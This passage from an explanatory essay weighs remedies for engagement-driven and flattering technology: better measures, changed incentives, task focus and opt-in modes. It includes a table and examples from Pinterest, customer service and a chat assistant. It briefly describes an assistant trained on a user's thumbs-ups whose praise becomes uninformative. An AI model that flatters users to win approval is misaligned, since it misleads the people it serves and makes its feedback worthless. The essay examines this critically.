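| Satisfaction can't be aimed at directly | Helps most | Helps, but can't replace sincerity | Fails on its own |
| The wrong thing is measured | Helps if there is a clear task | Helps most | Fails on its own |
| The company gets what it wants | The company has little reason to do it | The company ignores it when it costs money | Helps most |
| Users get what they want | Mostly unnecessary | Changes little | May remove things people value |

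A better measure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Suppose Pinterest asked people about regret and learned that they wished they had browsed less at night. If advertisers pay for that time, helping people browse less would cost the company money.

Changing the incentives doesn't solve a by-product problem either. A charity with no adverts or subscriptions could run Nadia's assistant and still train it on her thumbs-ups because it sincerely wanted to please her, and the assistant's praise would be as uninformative as before.

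Changing the incentives also requires a way to measure success. Even with an incentive that seems right, such as a fee for each customer problem solved, a company could earn money from people who had given up if it counted a problem as solved whenever the customer closed the chat.

Aiming at the task works well for spreadsheets and reasonably well for advice, where users can say what they are trying to achieve. It works much less well for a video app that someone opens after work to relax. That person has no task for the app to help with, so its designers have to estimate what they will enjoy.

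If users already get what they want, most of these remedies risk making things worse, and the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would probably agree. An opt-in mode is the safest remedy on this view because anyone who likes the current assistant can keep it. But if the problem is the company's interests, the company could offer the mode and make it hard to find.
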